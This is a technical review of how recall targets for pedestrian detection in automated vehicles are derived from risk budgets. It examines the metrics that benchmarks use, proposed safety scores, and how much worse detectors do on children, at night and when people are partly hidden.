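*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a recall target from acceptable risk for an aircraft system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. Because the pilots should see the sign anyway, the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor and allows one per 1,000 flight hours. Earlier work had divided that allowance among the possible causes of failure. With an average of two signs per flight, the detector's share comes to 2 misses in 10,000. The software confirms a sign once it has 6 detections in 12 images. If the images are independent, a per-image recall of 87.6% would just meet the limit, and Pai sets the requirement at 90% to leave a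 margin.

Multiplying miss rates across frames is valid only if a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. It often does, because consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light. A costume can cause the detector to miss someone in every frame. Low sun can dazzle the camera for as long as the car drives towards the sun, and a parked van can hide a child until she steps out.

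Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 is undetectable in every frame for a reason like this, and that the detector finds everyone else in 98.1% of frames. Its average per-frame recall falls only from 98.1% to 98.0%, but the car now misses at least 1 person in 1,000, which is 15 times the allowance. A faster camera would not help, because it would only add frames in which that person is undetectable.

Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for how long each gap in detection lasts. If a detector misses an object in 500 of 1,000 frames, the model gives the same error rate whether the misses form one long gap or 100 gaps of five frames each, although the long gap is far more dangerous. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the other vehicle more often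 reduced collisions only until it was detected about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect on collisions.

A requirement can directly limit gaps in detection. Salay and colleagues do this for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, with a lidar detector that runs at ten frames per second. The tracker drops the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, five more frames without braking make a crash unavoidable, so the detector has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times during the approach to cause a crash.

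To estimate how often this would happen, Salay and colleagues measured per-frame misses on public driving data and added a margin for sampling error. Assuming independent misses over an approach of up to 55 frames, they calculated that at most about 1 approach in 10,000 would contain 14 misses. They then multiplied by the exposure, one stopped vehicle every 500 metres, and assumed that every such approach ended in a crash. The result was 2.2 crashes per 10 million frames, or one every 5,000 kilometres, since the car covers 1.11 metres per frame. This is an upper limit for a research detector, not a forecast. A developer who compared the per-frame figure with an accepted rate per mile or per hour without converting the units would greatly underestimate the risk.

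Crowded scenes made up 3.5% of the data but almost nine-tenths of the estimated risk. The estimate was high because only 67 test frames showed a vehicle ahead in a crowd, which required a large margin for error. The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowds, at 4.5% of the vehicles ahead compared with 5.2% elsewhere. Children are also scarce in driving data, so a recall target for them would need a large margin for error too.

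The assumption that detection errors are independent from frame to frame also does not always hold. Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent, but not errors caused by a shiny surface, which reflects badly throughout the approach. A developer can allow for this by using a separate formula for each cause or by stating the target per encounter.

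### How false alarms limit the target

Braking at the first detection would reduce misses but cause more unnecessary braking, known as ghost braking. Betschinske and colleagues describe an example from ISO 21448 in which an AEB system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This limit is strict, since most ghost braking does not end in a crash. A developer can set a looser limit by dividing the accepted rate of harm by the chance that an episode of ghost braking leads to harm.

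Suppose, again for illustration, that the accepted rate is one rear-end collision per million kilometres. If another car is close behind in one in ten episodes of ghost braking, and one in five of those drivers cannot stop in time, 1 in 50 episodes ends in a collision. The system can therefore brake for nothing at most once every 20,000 kilometres. At 50 km/h, that is once in 400 hours, or about 14 million frames. A detector with 0.05 false positives per image would make about 720,000 false detections in that time, and the rest of the system would have to discard all but one of them.

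A car that waits for repeated detections to filter out false alarms travels further before it brakes. At ten frames per second, waiting for six detections takes at least 0.6 seconds, which is longer than the entire delay in the stopping-distance example. At 50 km/h, the car covers 8.3 metres in that time. A faster camera would shorten the wait, but its frames would be more alike and therefore less independent.

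False detections can also persist. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one that a tracker kept for 19 seconds, about 25 metres ahead of a car moving at 8 metres per second. No single frame required hard braking, but over the whole episode the unnecessary braking added up to 26 km/h of lost speed. Requiring three or even ten consecutive detections would not have removed this false detection.

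How strictly to limit ghost braking depends on how dangerous it is. Oboril and colleagues leave false alarms out of their motorway calculation, because a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h causes a severe crash only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025), however, considers remotely driven cars that brake hard whenever they lose their connection, and argues that this would cause additional rear-end collisions, since human drivers rarely brake that hard for no visible reason. Such a system could do more harm than good. A brief false alarm on an open road is a smaller risk than repeated hard braking in dense traffic, so the limit on ghost braking, like the recall target, should depend on where the car drives.

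### Derived and adopted numbers

Few published requirements include a recall figure derived from an accepted collision rate. Gauerhof and colleagues derive their 50-metre range from braking, but not their rule that the detector may miss a person in no more than one frame in five. They justify that rule by the car's limited computing power and by the next component's ability to ignore changes that last a single frame, at 30 frames per second. They also require the detector to place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position, which they judge to be a sufficient safety margin. None of these requirements is stated as a recall percentage or derived from a risk budget.

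Borg and colleagues adapted the one-in-five rule for a camera with ten frames per second and required their system to meet it in 99% of five-frame sequences. If misses were independent, that would take a per-frame recall of about 97%, well above their 93% target. They set that target separately from the sequence requirement, adopting it from an example in the University of York's guidance.

Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* describes a process connected with NHTSA's tests of pedestrian AEB. The developer states the safety requirements, identifies the objects and crash situations that matter, and checks whether the training images cover them. Track tests then record whether the car's collision warning goes off. Hsu calls for "sufficient" images and test runs but sets no recall target. The only numerical threshold for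 judging the results is the conventional significance level of 0.05. It is used to decide whether a car reacts differently to crossing and non-crossing pedestrians, so a car that missed both equally often would pass that comparison.

Later work sometimes reuses a derived number. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) takes both the nine missed frames plus five and the stopped-car scenario from Salay and colleagues. Reusing the number is reasonable only for a car with the same speed, brakes, tracker and frame rate as the original.

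| Work | Requirement | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Gauerhof and colleagues | Detection at 50 metres | Derived from comfortable braking |
| Gauerhof and colleagues | At most one frame in five missed | Chosen to suit the frame rate and later software |
| Borg and colleagues | Detection below four seconds TTC | Adopted, then checked against braking distance |
| Salay and colleagues | Fewer than 14 missed frames per approach | Derived from the tracker and braking |
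| *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* | Nine missed frames plus five | Adopted from Salay and colleagues |
| Oboril and colleagues | Five serious misses per million hours | Derived from a target crash rate |
| Pai | 90% recall per image | Derived from an existing safety limit, with a margin |
| Hsu | No recall figure | Not applicable |

Only two requirements in the table start from an accepted rate of failure, and they concern motorway traffic and airport signs, not pedestrians. An adopted number may be right, but a developer who uses one still has to show that meeting it makes the car safe enough.

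### Whose driving sets the standard

A risk budget starts from an accepted collision rate, but there is no agreement on how to set that rate. The simplest benchmark is the average human driver, because crash statistics already exist. Oboril and colleagues consider 10 to 100 times better than a human a good target. They also quote a German government ethics commission, which held that licensing automated vehicles requires "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If the earlier example's rate of one pedestrian hit per 300 million miles were the human rate, a 10- to 100-fold improvement would tighten the allowance from 1 miss in 15,000 to between 1 in 150,000 and 1 in 1.5 million.

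The average for human drivers includes those who are drunk, tired or speeding, so an automated car could beat it by never driving drunk and still hit children whom any sober driver would have seen. One response is to compare the car with a safer baseline. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines a positive risk balance as lower risk than a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. This is a harder standard than the average car on the road, since nearly all new cars in the United States have automatic emergency braking. Another principle, known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

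An attentive driver is a stricter standard than an average one in most situations, and the UN regulation adopted in June 2026 uses a similar standard, a competent human driver. Investigators can also apply it to a single crash by asking whether such a driver would have avoided it. But people are slower than machines in some respects. If a person appears 22 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, an attentive driver who takes one second to react, and then brakes as hard as the car in the earlier example, hits the person at about 32 km/h. The automated car, with its half-second delay, can stop. If its detector misses the person for half a second, it hits them at the same speed as the attentive driver would, so it meets the standard even though it could have avoided the collision.

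A third yardstick, the absence of unreasonable risk, does not depend on human performance. One way to apply it is to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If a developer could prevent many collisions by making the car pass parked vans more slowly, it would have to do so or explain why that was impractical, even if the car already outperformed human drivers. However, "reasonable" has no numerical definition, and developers, regulators and bereaved parents may understand it differently.

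Regulators have combined these ideas without fully reconciling them. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Yet both take human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. Only the EU rules tie the acceptance criteria to the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), so the UN regulation is less clear about which human drivers and roads to use for the comparison.

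However it is set, an overall limit can hide poor detection of children, just as an overall recall score can. If children make up 5% of critical encounters, a detector that misses 1 child in 1,500 and 1 adult in 28,500 meets the overall allowance of 1 in 15,000, although it misses children 19 times as often as adults. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes separate "global" and "scenario-based" acceptance criteria. Under a scenario-based criterion for encounters with children, this detector could fail despite meeting the overall allowance.

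## Tests on recorded images and the metrics they use

The easiest way to check a recall target is to run the detector on recorded drives in which people have already marked the pedestrians. Developers can repeat the test after every software change, and it puts nobody at risk. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that scoring a detector from recorded data took about four minutes, while testing one in a driving simulator took three days. The limitation of this method is that the recording stays the same whatever the detector reports.

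### From labelled images to a score

CityPersons, a widely used benchmark, has 5,000 images of city streets. Developers train on 2,975, use 500 to compare versions and keep 1,525 for the final test (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *DensePed-Lite*). Each labelled person has one box around the whole body, including any hidden part, and another around the visible part. The person's visibility is the area of the visible box divided by the area of the whole-body box. To score a detector, a program matches its boxes to the labelled ones by intersection over union (IoU) and counts hits, misses and false positives.

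These counts change with the confidence threshold, but a benchmark needs one number to rank detectors. Pedestrian benchmarks mostly use the log-average miss rate, which Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, set out. The program finds the threshold at which the detector makes 0.01 false positives per image and notes the miss rate there. It repeats this at eight more levels, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, up to one false positive per image. The score is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates:

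log-average miss rate = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m₉)^(1/9)

Because the rates are multiplied together, halving one of them improves the score by the same proportion whether it drops from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. The score is not the share of people a car would miss. For example, if a detector's miss rate falls in equal proportional steps from 30% at the first level to 3% at the last, its log-average miss rate is about 9.5%, which matches its actual miss rate at only one of the nine levels.

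Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the confidence threshold is lowered. A detector that found everyone before making its first false detection would score 100. AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, while a stricter version averages the results for IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Wang and colleagues' own detector scores 62.1 on AP50 and 38.6 on the stricter version, with the same images and boxes.

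A car on the road runs its detector at one threshold, so any recall requirement should be compared with the recall at that threshold. Neither summary score includes that figure.

### How two detectors swap places

Suppose ten test images contain ten pedestrians. Detector A's eight highest-scoring detections are real people, the rest are false, and it misses the other two pedestrians. Detector B's two highest-scoring detections are a poster and a shop dummy, and its next nine are real people. The software that processes the detections can discard two false ones in ten images, so the developer sets each detector's threshold to let two false detections through.

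| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision (higher is better) | 80 | 74 |
| Log-average miss rate (lower is better) | 20% | 46% |
| Recall at the deployed threshold | 80% | 90% |

AP here follows the usual convention, in which the precision counted at each level of recall is the highest the detector reaches at that level or above. Detector A has a precision of 100% up to a recall of 80%, so its AP is 80. Detector B has 9 correct detections out of 11, or 82%, up to a recall of 90%, so its AP is 74. B does even worse on log-average miss rate, because it detects no one at the six strictest false-positive levels. A scores better on both metrics but misses twice as many people when used in the car.

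In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CityPersons, YOLOv10n has a slightly higher AP50 than YOLOv11n, at 60.4 against 59.6, but slightly lower recall, at 50.2% against 51.3%. The two models' precision also differs, so part of the recall gap may come from where each model's threshold was set. The threshold can affect recall far more than the choice of detector does. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that ALFNet, a pedestrian detector, missed 7% of people when every detection counted, 34% at a threshold of 0.25 and 61% at 0.75.

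### The benchmarks and their current scores

The Caltech benchmark of 2009, made from video of city traffic, set the pattern for later ones. Its original labels had flaws. Zhang (2017), in *CityPersons*, trained on a corrected set with better-aligned boxes and fewer people left unlabelled, and reported test results on both the old and the new labels. That paper also introduced the CityPersons dataset. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, released more than 47,300 images from 31 cities in 12 countries, with over 238,200 labelled people. The dataset includes night scenes, and its leaderboard ranks results on them separately.

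That leaderboard no longer accepts entries. The table lists its final best results, from the EuroCity Persons Dataset's *Detection benchmark*, alongside scores on CityPersons. The table's 2026 entry, CLASP, comes from *CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks* (2026). All figures are log-average miss rates. The "reasonable" column covers people who are fairly large and mostly visible, but the two benchmarks define occlusion differently.

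| Benchmark and detector | Reasonable | Occluded |
|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons by day, SPNet (2020) | 4.2% | 21.6% |
| EuroCity Persons at night, SPNet (2020) | 6.6% | 23.1% |
| CityPersons, F2DNet (2022) | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| CityPersons, LSFM with extra training data | 6.4% | 24.7% |
| CityPersons, CLASP (2026) | 9.2% | 37.4% |

The LSFM figures come from a leaderboard, HyperAI's *Pedestrian Detection On Citypersons*. CLASP is a general method for analysing images of people, and its developers tested it on six tasks, only one of which was pedestrian detection, so its score doesn't show the best that is possible in 2026. But in every row, occlusion multiplies the miss rate by a factor of 3.5 to 5.

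The same weakness appears on KITTI, a dataset from German roads. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) found that a YOLOv8 detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones. A detector trained on KITTI also did worse on unfamiliar streets, with its AP50 falling from 88 on KITTI to 45 on 350 images from Lagos, Nigeria. One trained on CityPersons reached 74 on the same Lagos images, so the choice of training data accounts for much of the loss. However, the datasets differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

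Small, fast detectors that can fit in a car's computer still miss many people. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, their recall on CityPersons ranges from 43% to 54%. Shrinking the images from 2,048 to 640 pixels wide probably lowers recall, since it reduces a person 50 pixels tall to about 16 pixels.

### Who counts as a pedestrian in the test

The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons includes people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Detecting or missing anyone else does not affect the detector's score. The EuroCity Persons Dataset rules also exclude people behind glass, people sitting or lying down, and groups too small or too dense to label one by one. Most people behind glass are in no danger from the car, but the rules also exclude someone who has fallen in the road and could be hit.

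Benchmarks can also count people no car could hit. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the Caltech dataset labels people walking through an enclosed corridor above the street.

Feifel and colleagues, who first presented their work in 2022, show an example in which the reasonable subset excludes a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. They therefore re-sorted the CityPersons validation labels. A clearly visible person counts as "foreground" if they are within 22 metres, the distance a car needs for an emergency stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road, plus a margin. By this rule the set has 348 foreground people and 1,269 in the background, so distant people dominate the usual score. The foreground group still misses some nearby people, because heavily hidden people go into separate groups however close they are, as would a child half hidden by a parked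 van.

They then trained 44 detectors, 11 on each of four network designs, and scored them again, counting only "ghost detections" (false detections with no person nearby) as false positives. The design that had ranked last on the reasonable subset, with an average of 11.6%, came second for foreground people, at 1.9%. The design that had ranked second, at 10.5%, came last, at 2.8%. A developer choosing between these two designs by the standard score could have picked the one that did worse on the people nearest the car.

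Feifel and colleagues also looked for the highest threshold at which each detector missed the fewest foreground people. This threshold varied widely, even between training runs of the same design, so a developer has to set it for each trained network. Seven of the 44 detectors missed someone in the foreground even at a threshold of 0.01. The others found everyone in the foreground, but at the thresholds this required, even the best of them produced 0.48 ghost detections per image, or about five a second at ten frames a second.

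### Weighting a miss by its danger

A metric can give each object a weight that falls with distance, which is less crude than sorting people into near and far. Schreier and colleagues tested whether this predicts collisions better, using 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car on 36 routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Ordinary AP had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of collisions, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Dividing each object's weight by its distance raised the correlation to 0.955. The distance-weighted score was worse at predicting overall driving performance, which includes completing the route, because it favours detectors that make the car drive defensively.

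A planner-centred metric measures whether a detection error changes what the car does. The tester runs the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how far apart the two paths are. Missing a person behind the car then does not affect the score. In Schreier and colleagues' tests, the average distance between paths had a correlation of only 0.77 with collisions. The metric can also miss detection errors when the planner itself is flawed. If the planner would have ignored a child on the kerb anyway, failing to detect her changes neither the path nor the score. All these results come from one planner, and the metrics might rank differently with another.

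The direction of an error also matters. A box drawn one metre too far away can have the same IoU as one drawn one metre too near, but the first leads the car to brake late, while the second only makes it cautious. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a score that is higher when a box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. Combined with a standard detection score, it had a correlation of 0.925 with collisions in their earlier simulations, compared with 0.70 for AP averaged over classes. AP predicted collisions much better in Schreier and colleagues' simulations, so how well it does so depends on the detectors and the simulated car.

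Liao and colleagues also trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, with a similar measure that gives more weight to the near side of each object. On recorded nuScenes drives, the share of planned paths that hit something fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. The standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer who looked only at that score would have rejected the safer version.

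Weighting can exclude pedestrians who matter to safety. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe errors and treats a box as a miss if it places an object's nearest surface too far away. But it first discards occluded objects to concentrate on those that affect the planned path. This removes a pedestrian about to step out from behind a van, who may affect the path more than anyone in view.

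### Two attempts at a single safety score

Two papers posted in December 2025 go further and combine distance, time and injury in one number from 0 to 1. Both come from the same group at the University of Tübingen. The older, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, dates from a 2020 conference. Its detection score starts from two familiar quantities:

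detection score = (accuracy + precision of fit) ÷ 2

accuracy = 1 − (misses + false positives) ÷ real objects

Precision of fit is the average IoU of the matched objects. If the system also tracks objects, the metric takes a weighted average of the detection score and a similar tracking score. It then penalizes badly fitting boxes more when the object is close. It also lowers the score for late detection, starting 0.1 seconds after an object comes within its safety distance, and the score reaches zero when the delay equals the car's braking time. Finally, it multiplies the score by a factor for the worst collision that a missed object could cause: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for probable death.

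Volk and colleagues demonstrate the metric on a KITTI scene with nine objects. The example detector finds five and makes no false detections, so its recall is 5/9, or 56%, and its precision is 100%. One of the four missed objects is a cyclist on a collision course, so the factor for probable death applies and the safety score is zero.

Volk and colleagues made the recorded scene more dangerous by increasing the speeds until the metric predicted a collision. The score of zero also depends entirely on the last factor. Accuracy in this scene is 5/9, and if the matched boxes had an average IoU of 0.8, the score before deductions would be 0.68. A factor of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.34. Volk and colleagues chose the factors themselves rather than deriving them from injury data. They fixed the value for probable death at 0, spaced the middle two evenly, and kept the others mild so that the score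 would not drop too fast.

A score of zero is a reasonable warning, but it cannot be used to rank detectors. A detector that found eight of the nine objects and missed only the cyclist would also score zero, as would one that found nothing.

On a simulated country road, a detector with a recall of 14% received a safety score of 0.79, which is "very good" on the paper's scale. The formula above would give at most 0.57, even with perfectly fitting boxes, because accuracy cannot exceed recall. The calculation presumably leaves out an object that was too far away to matter, but the formulas do not include that step.

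Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, replace the fixed factors with a calculation for each object. Criticality, written c, measures how urgently the car needs to know about the object. For a vehicle on a collision course it depends on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

c = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four. For a pedestrian, c is 1 inside a circle whose radius is the distance they would cover in four seconds. Severity is a number from 0 to 1 based on crash statistics, and the weight w of a missed object is its criticality times its severity. The object score is then:

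object score = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) ÷ (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

The factors of 16 and 4 are meant to give the two worst misses the most weight. The paper's instruction to sort the objects in increasing order would do the opposite, so it is probably a mistake. A second formula combines the object score with a lane detection score, again giving more weight to the worse of the two. A final step adds a bonus or penalty depending on whether a missed object lies in the detected lane.

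The pedestrian circle is hard to defend for a fast car because its radius depends on the pedestrian's speed but not on the car's. At normal walking speed the radius is 5 to 6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in under half a second, before the brakes in the earlier stopping-distance example would act. A person standing still in the lane has a circle of zero radius, and the paper gives no criticality for pedestrians outside their circle.

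Severity depends on the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. The formula gives older people a higher probability of serious injury, which may reflect the crash data but makes a missed child count for less than a missed adult. With speed in km/h, it gives an eight-year-old hit at 50 km/h a 62% probability of serious injury and a 75-year-old 92%, which convert to severities of 0.50 and 0.73. If the car detects two other cars with a criticality of 0.5 each but misses a pedestrian inside the circle, the object score is 0.57 when the pedestrian is the child and 0.37 when it is the 75-year-old. At 40 km/h the child's probability of serious injury is still 34%, but the method treats any probability under 50% as no harm to the pedestrian.

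The verbal labels are also a matter of choice. Both papers associate scores between 0.4 and 0.6 with a "low probability of minor injuries", but Volk and colleagues call that range "good" and Gamerdinger and colleagues call it "bad". The case of the missed eight-year-old above would score in this range.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested their metric on 4,995 frames from 159 crash scenes in the DeepAccident dataset. Average recall was 95% and average precision was above 99%, but the combined safety score averaged 0.55 and fell as low as 0.01. In one scene, the system missed a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the object score dropped from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a conventional average of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

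This confirms that good conventional scores can coexist with a fatal miss, because those scores are averages. It does not show how often real detectors fail this way, because Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical sensor models built to create dangerous misses on purpose. Each crash was between two vehicles, so the pedestrian formulas were not tested on a pedestrian collision. Neither paper checks its score against collisions in a driving simulation, although Schreier and colleagues and Liao and colleagues did so with theirs. Until someone does, a developer could use either score to find scenes worth inspecting, but not to decide whether a detector passes.

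### What a recording cannot show

Every score in this section is calculated as if the labels were correct. If annotators overlook a person and the detector finds them, the detection counts as a false positive. If the detector also overlooks them, the miss is not counted and the measured recall is too high. The second case is more worrying because people and networks are likely to struggle with the same dark or half-hidden figures. Annotators can also label things that are not people. If one label in 200 marks a statue or a reflection, a perfect detector will appear to miss 0.5% of people, so the dataset cannot be used to confirm a recall of 99.9%.

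The number of labels can also exaggerate the evidence, because frames of the same person are not independent. A thousand people filmed in 50 frames each produce 50,000 labelled boxes, but an error margin that treats every box as separate evidence will be too narrow. Onyenweaku and colleagues had a similar problem when they pooled results from three training runs of one detector, since the same pedestrian could appear three times. They calculated their margins by resampling pedestrians instead of detections. This correction mattered most for people who were close and heavily hidden. Within 10 metres, they had 26 detections of such people, from only 10 individuals.

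A recording also cannot show how the car would have responded to a detection. Suppose a human driver passed a pedestrian at 40 km/h while the cameras were running. A detector that reports her at 30 metres would have made an automated car slow down, and its cameras would then have recorded a different scene. A detector that reports her at 12 metres may score as well on recall, although the car would have hit her. Testers can set a minimum detection distance, but they still have to make assumptions about how the tracker, planner and brakes would have behaved.

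Studies of complete driving systems suggest that such assumptions are risky. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared errors on recorded data with driving performance in simulation and found an even weaker relationship than earlier studies had reported. Small errors can add up once the car acts on them. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the results of eight driving methods on a recorded benchmark with their results in simulation. The overall benchmark score predicted simulated driving well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation for its collision component was only 0.45. Nearly all the methods had reached the top of the collision scale on the recordings, so their collision scores barely distinguished the safer methods from the rest.

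## Tests on children, darkness and occlusion

A detector can reach its recall target on a whole test set and still miss many people in one small part of it. Developers use slice testing to find such parts. The developer chooses properties that might make people harder to detect, such as being a child, being out at night or standing half behind a car, and labels every pedestrian in the test set for each property. The people who share a property form a slice. The developer calculates recall for each slice, with a margin of error, and the detector passes only if it meets the target in all of them. Borg and colleagues included slices for children and for occluded people when they tested their simulated braking system.

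### How many people a slice needs

Suppose a slice contains 200 children and the detector finds 190 of them, a recall of 95%. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of people)

This gives a margin of 3.0 percentage points, so recall is probably between 92% and 98%. The formula is inaccurate when recall is close to 100%, and the Wilson interval, which is more accurate there, gives 91.0% to 97.3%. The detector might therefore miss between one child in 37 and one in 11. This result does not show that the detector meets a 95% target. It would have to find at least 197 of the 200 children to lift the bottom of the interval above 95%. The calculation also assumes 200 different children, not 200 frames of a few.

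Combining properties quickly leaves very few people to test. If 12% of the 200 children appear at night, that leaves 24, and if a quarter of those are heavily occluded, only 6 remain. A detector that finds all six has a measured recall of 100%, but the interval runs from 61% to 100%. If children make up 3% of pedestrians, a developer who collected images at random would have to label about 220,000 pedestrians to get 200 children who are both in the dark and heavily occluded.

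Testing many slices also produces failures by chance. If a good detector has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent slices, it will fail at least one 64% of the time. The developer can collect more data for the slice that failed, but repeating the test until the detector passes would allow a bad detector to pass.

### The measured gap for children

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four general object detectors and four pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100k, an American dataset. Two annotators labelled 20,115 people as adults or children, and only 591 were children. They also labelled 16,070 people as male or female. BDD100k already had skin tone labels for 3,513 people.

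| Groups compared | Average miss rates | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adults and children | 23.7% and 43.9% | 20.1 |
| Males and females | 20.3% and 21.5% | 1.2 |
| Light and dark skin | 30.1% and 29.7% | −0.4 |

The first gap is a difference of 20.14 percentage points, although the paper's abstract describes it as "20.14% higher". The detectors missed children 1.8 times as often as adults, and all eight missed children significantly more often.

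The gap between adult and child miss rates is a poor guide to which detector is safest. CSP, a pedestrian detector, had the smallest gap, missing 38% of adults and 50% of children. Faster R-CNN, a general detector, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. A developer who prioritized equal treatment would choose CSP, even though it missed nearly twice as many children as Faster R-CNN. Setting a recall target for each slice avoids that mistake. However, the comparison does not include false alarm rates, so some of the difference may come from the detectors' confidence thresholds.

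The average gap for skin tone was not significant, but three of the general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. An early press release about the study, King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned people. The later version of the paper no longer supports that figure.

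The detectors' average miss rate rose from 19% by day to 38% at night for adults, and from 41% to 63% for children. The miss rate was almost the same for females and males by day, but at night it was 3.4 percentage points higher for females, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

The published percentages for children are consistent with a sample of only 71 at night and 20 in rain. Cascade R-CNN, one of the general detectors, missed 26% of children by day and 34% at night. Because the night sample is so small, the uncertainty interval for the night figure runs from 24% to 45%, which includes the daytime rate. The data are therefore not enough to confirm that this detector finds children less reliably in the dark.

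The average age gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3). Three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer had a statistically significant gap in rain, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may marginally reduce bias. But the gap probably lost its significance because the rain data included so few children, rather than because bias fell.

To check whether the imbalance between adults and children had distorted the results, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with as few as 20% of the adults. The age gap hardly changed, but the number of children stayed the same, so the check does not make up for how few there were. Li and colleagues also labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, so their data has no heavily occluded children.

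### Small size or young age

Detectors may miss children because children look small in the image, are rare in training data, or move and stand differently from adults. A higher-resolution camera would help with small size, and more training images of children would help with the other two. Scoring may also account for part of the gap between children and adults, because the same error in pixels lowers IoU more for a small box.

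Li and colleagues suggest that size is responsible. They found that children and missed pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes, but they did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels.

An earlier study, Brandão's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), partly corrected for size by counting only people who were fairly near the camera and mostly visible. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, 1.4 times as often on average. However, the children counted would still tend to be smaller than the adults, and they accounted for only about 41 of the 589 boxes (7%). The methods are also old, and only two of the 33 tested were deep neural networks.

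Simulation can control more of the scene. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, argue that real images cannot separate the effects of weather, distance and appearance, since nobody can photograph the same people in the same street in every kind of weather. They used the CARLA driving simulator to vary the pedestrians, fog and darkness, and tested DETR, a detector that considers the whole image at once. Body size and skin tone both affected detection, but how much depended on who was in the scene. In heavy fog, some of DETR's false detections had confidence scores as high as 0.8, so a moderately high threshold would not remove them.

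A simulated child is still smaller in the image than an adult at the same distance, so the simulation does not separate size from age either. A direct test would compare people of equal height in pixels, such as a child 20 metres away and a taller adult 30 metres away. If the detector missed both equally often, size would explain the gap. None of the three studies makes this comparison. Even if size explained the whole gap, the recall target for children should stay the same, because the car has to detect the child at her actual distance. In this example, she is ten metres closer than the adult, so the car has less time to brake.

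### Occlusion and posture in newer detectors

Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests on European streets cover newer detectors, including YOLOv12, and far more people than Li and colleagues' study. The researchers did not label age, so the tests cannot show whether the gap for children has narrowed. They used labels for 17 points on each body, such as the knees, wrists and eyes, to measure how occlusion and posture affect detection.

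Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that, at a confidence threshold of 0.25, an occluded joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. Lower-body occlusion is common and dangerous because a parked car typically hides the legs. But the three figures don't fairly rank the body parts, because an eye also counts as occluded when a person in full view is facing away.

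The effect also depends heavily on the detector. Occluding the right knee raised the miss rate by about 7 points for Cascade R-CNN and 33 for the larger YOLOv12 model.

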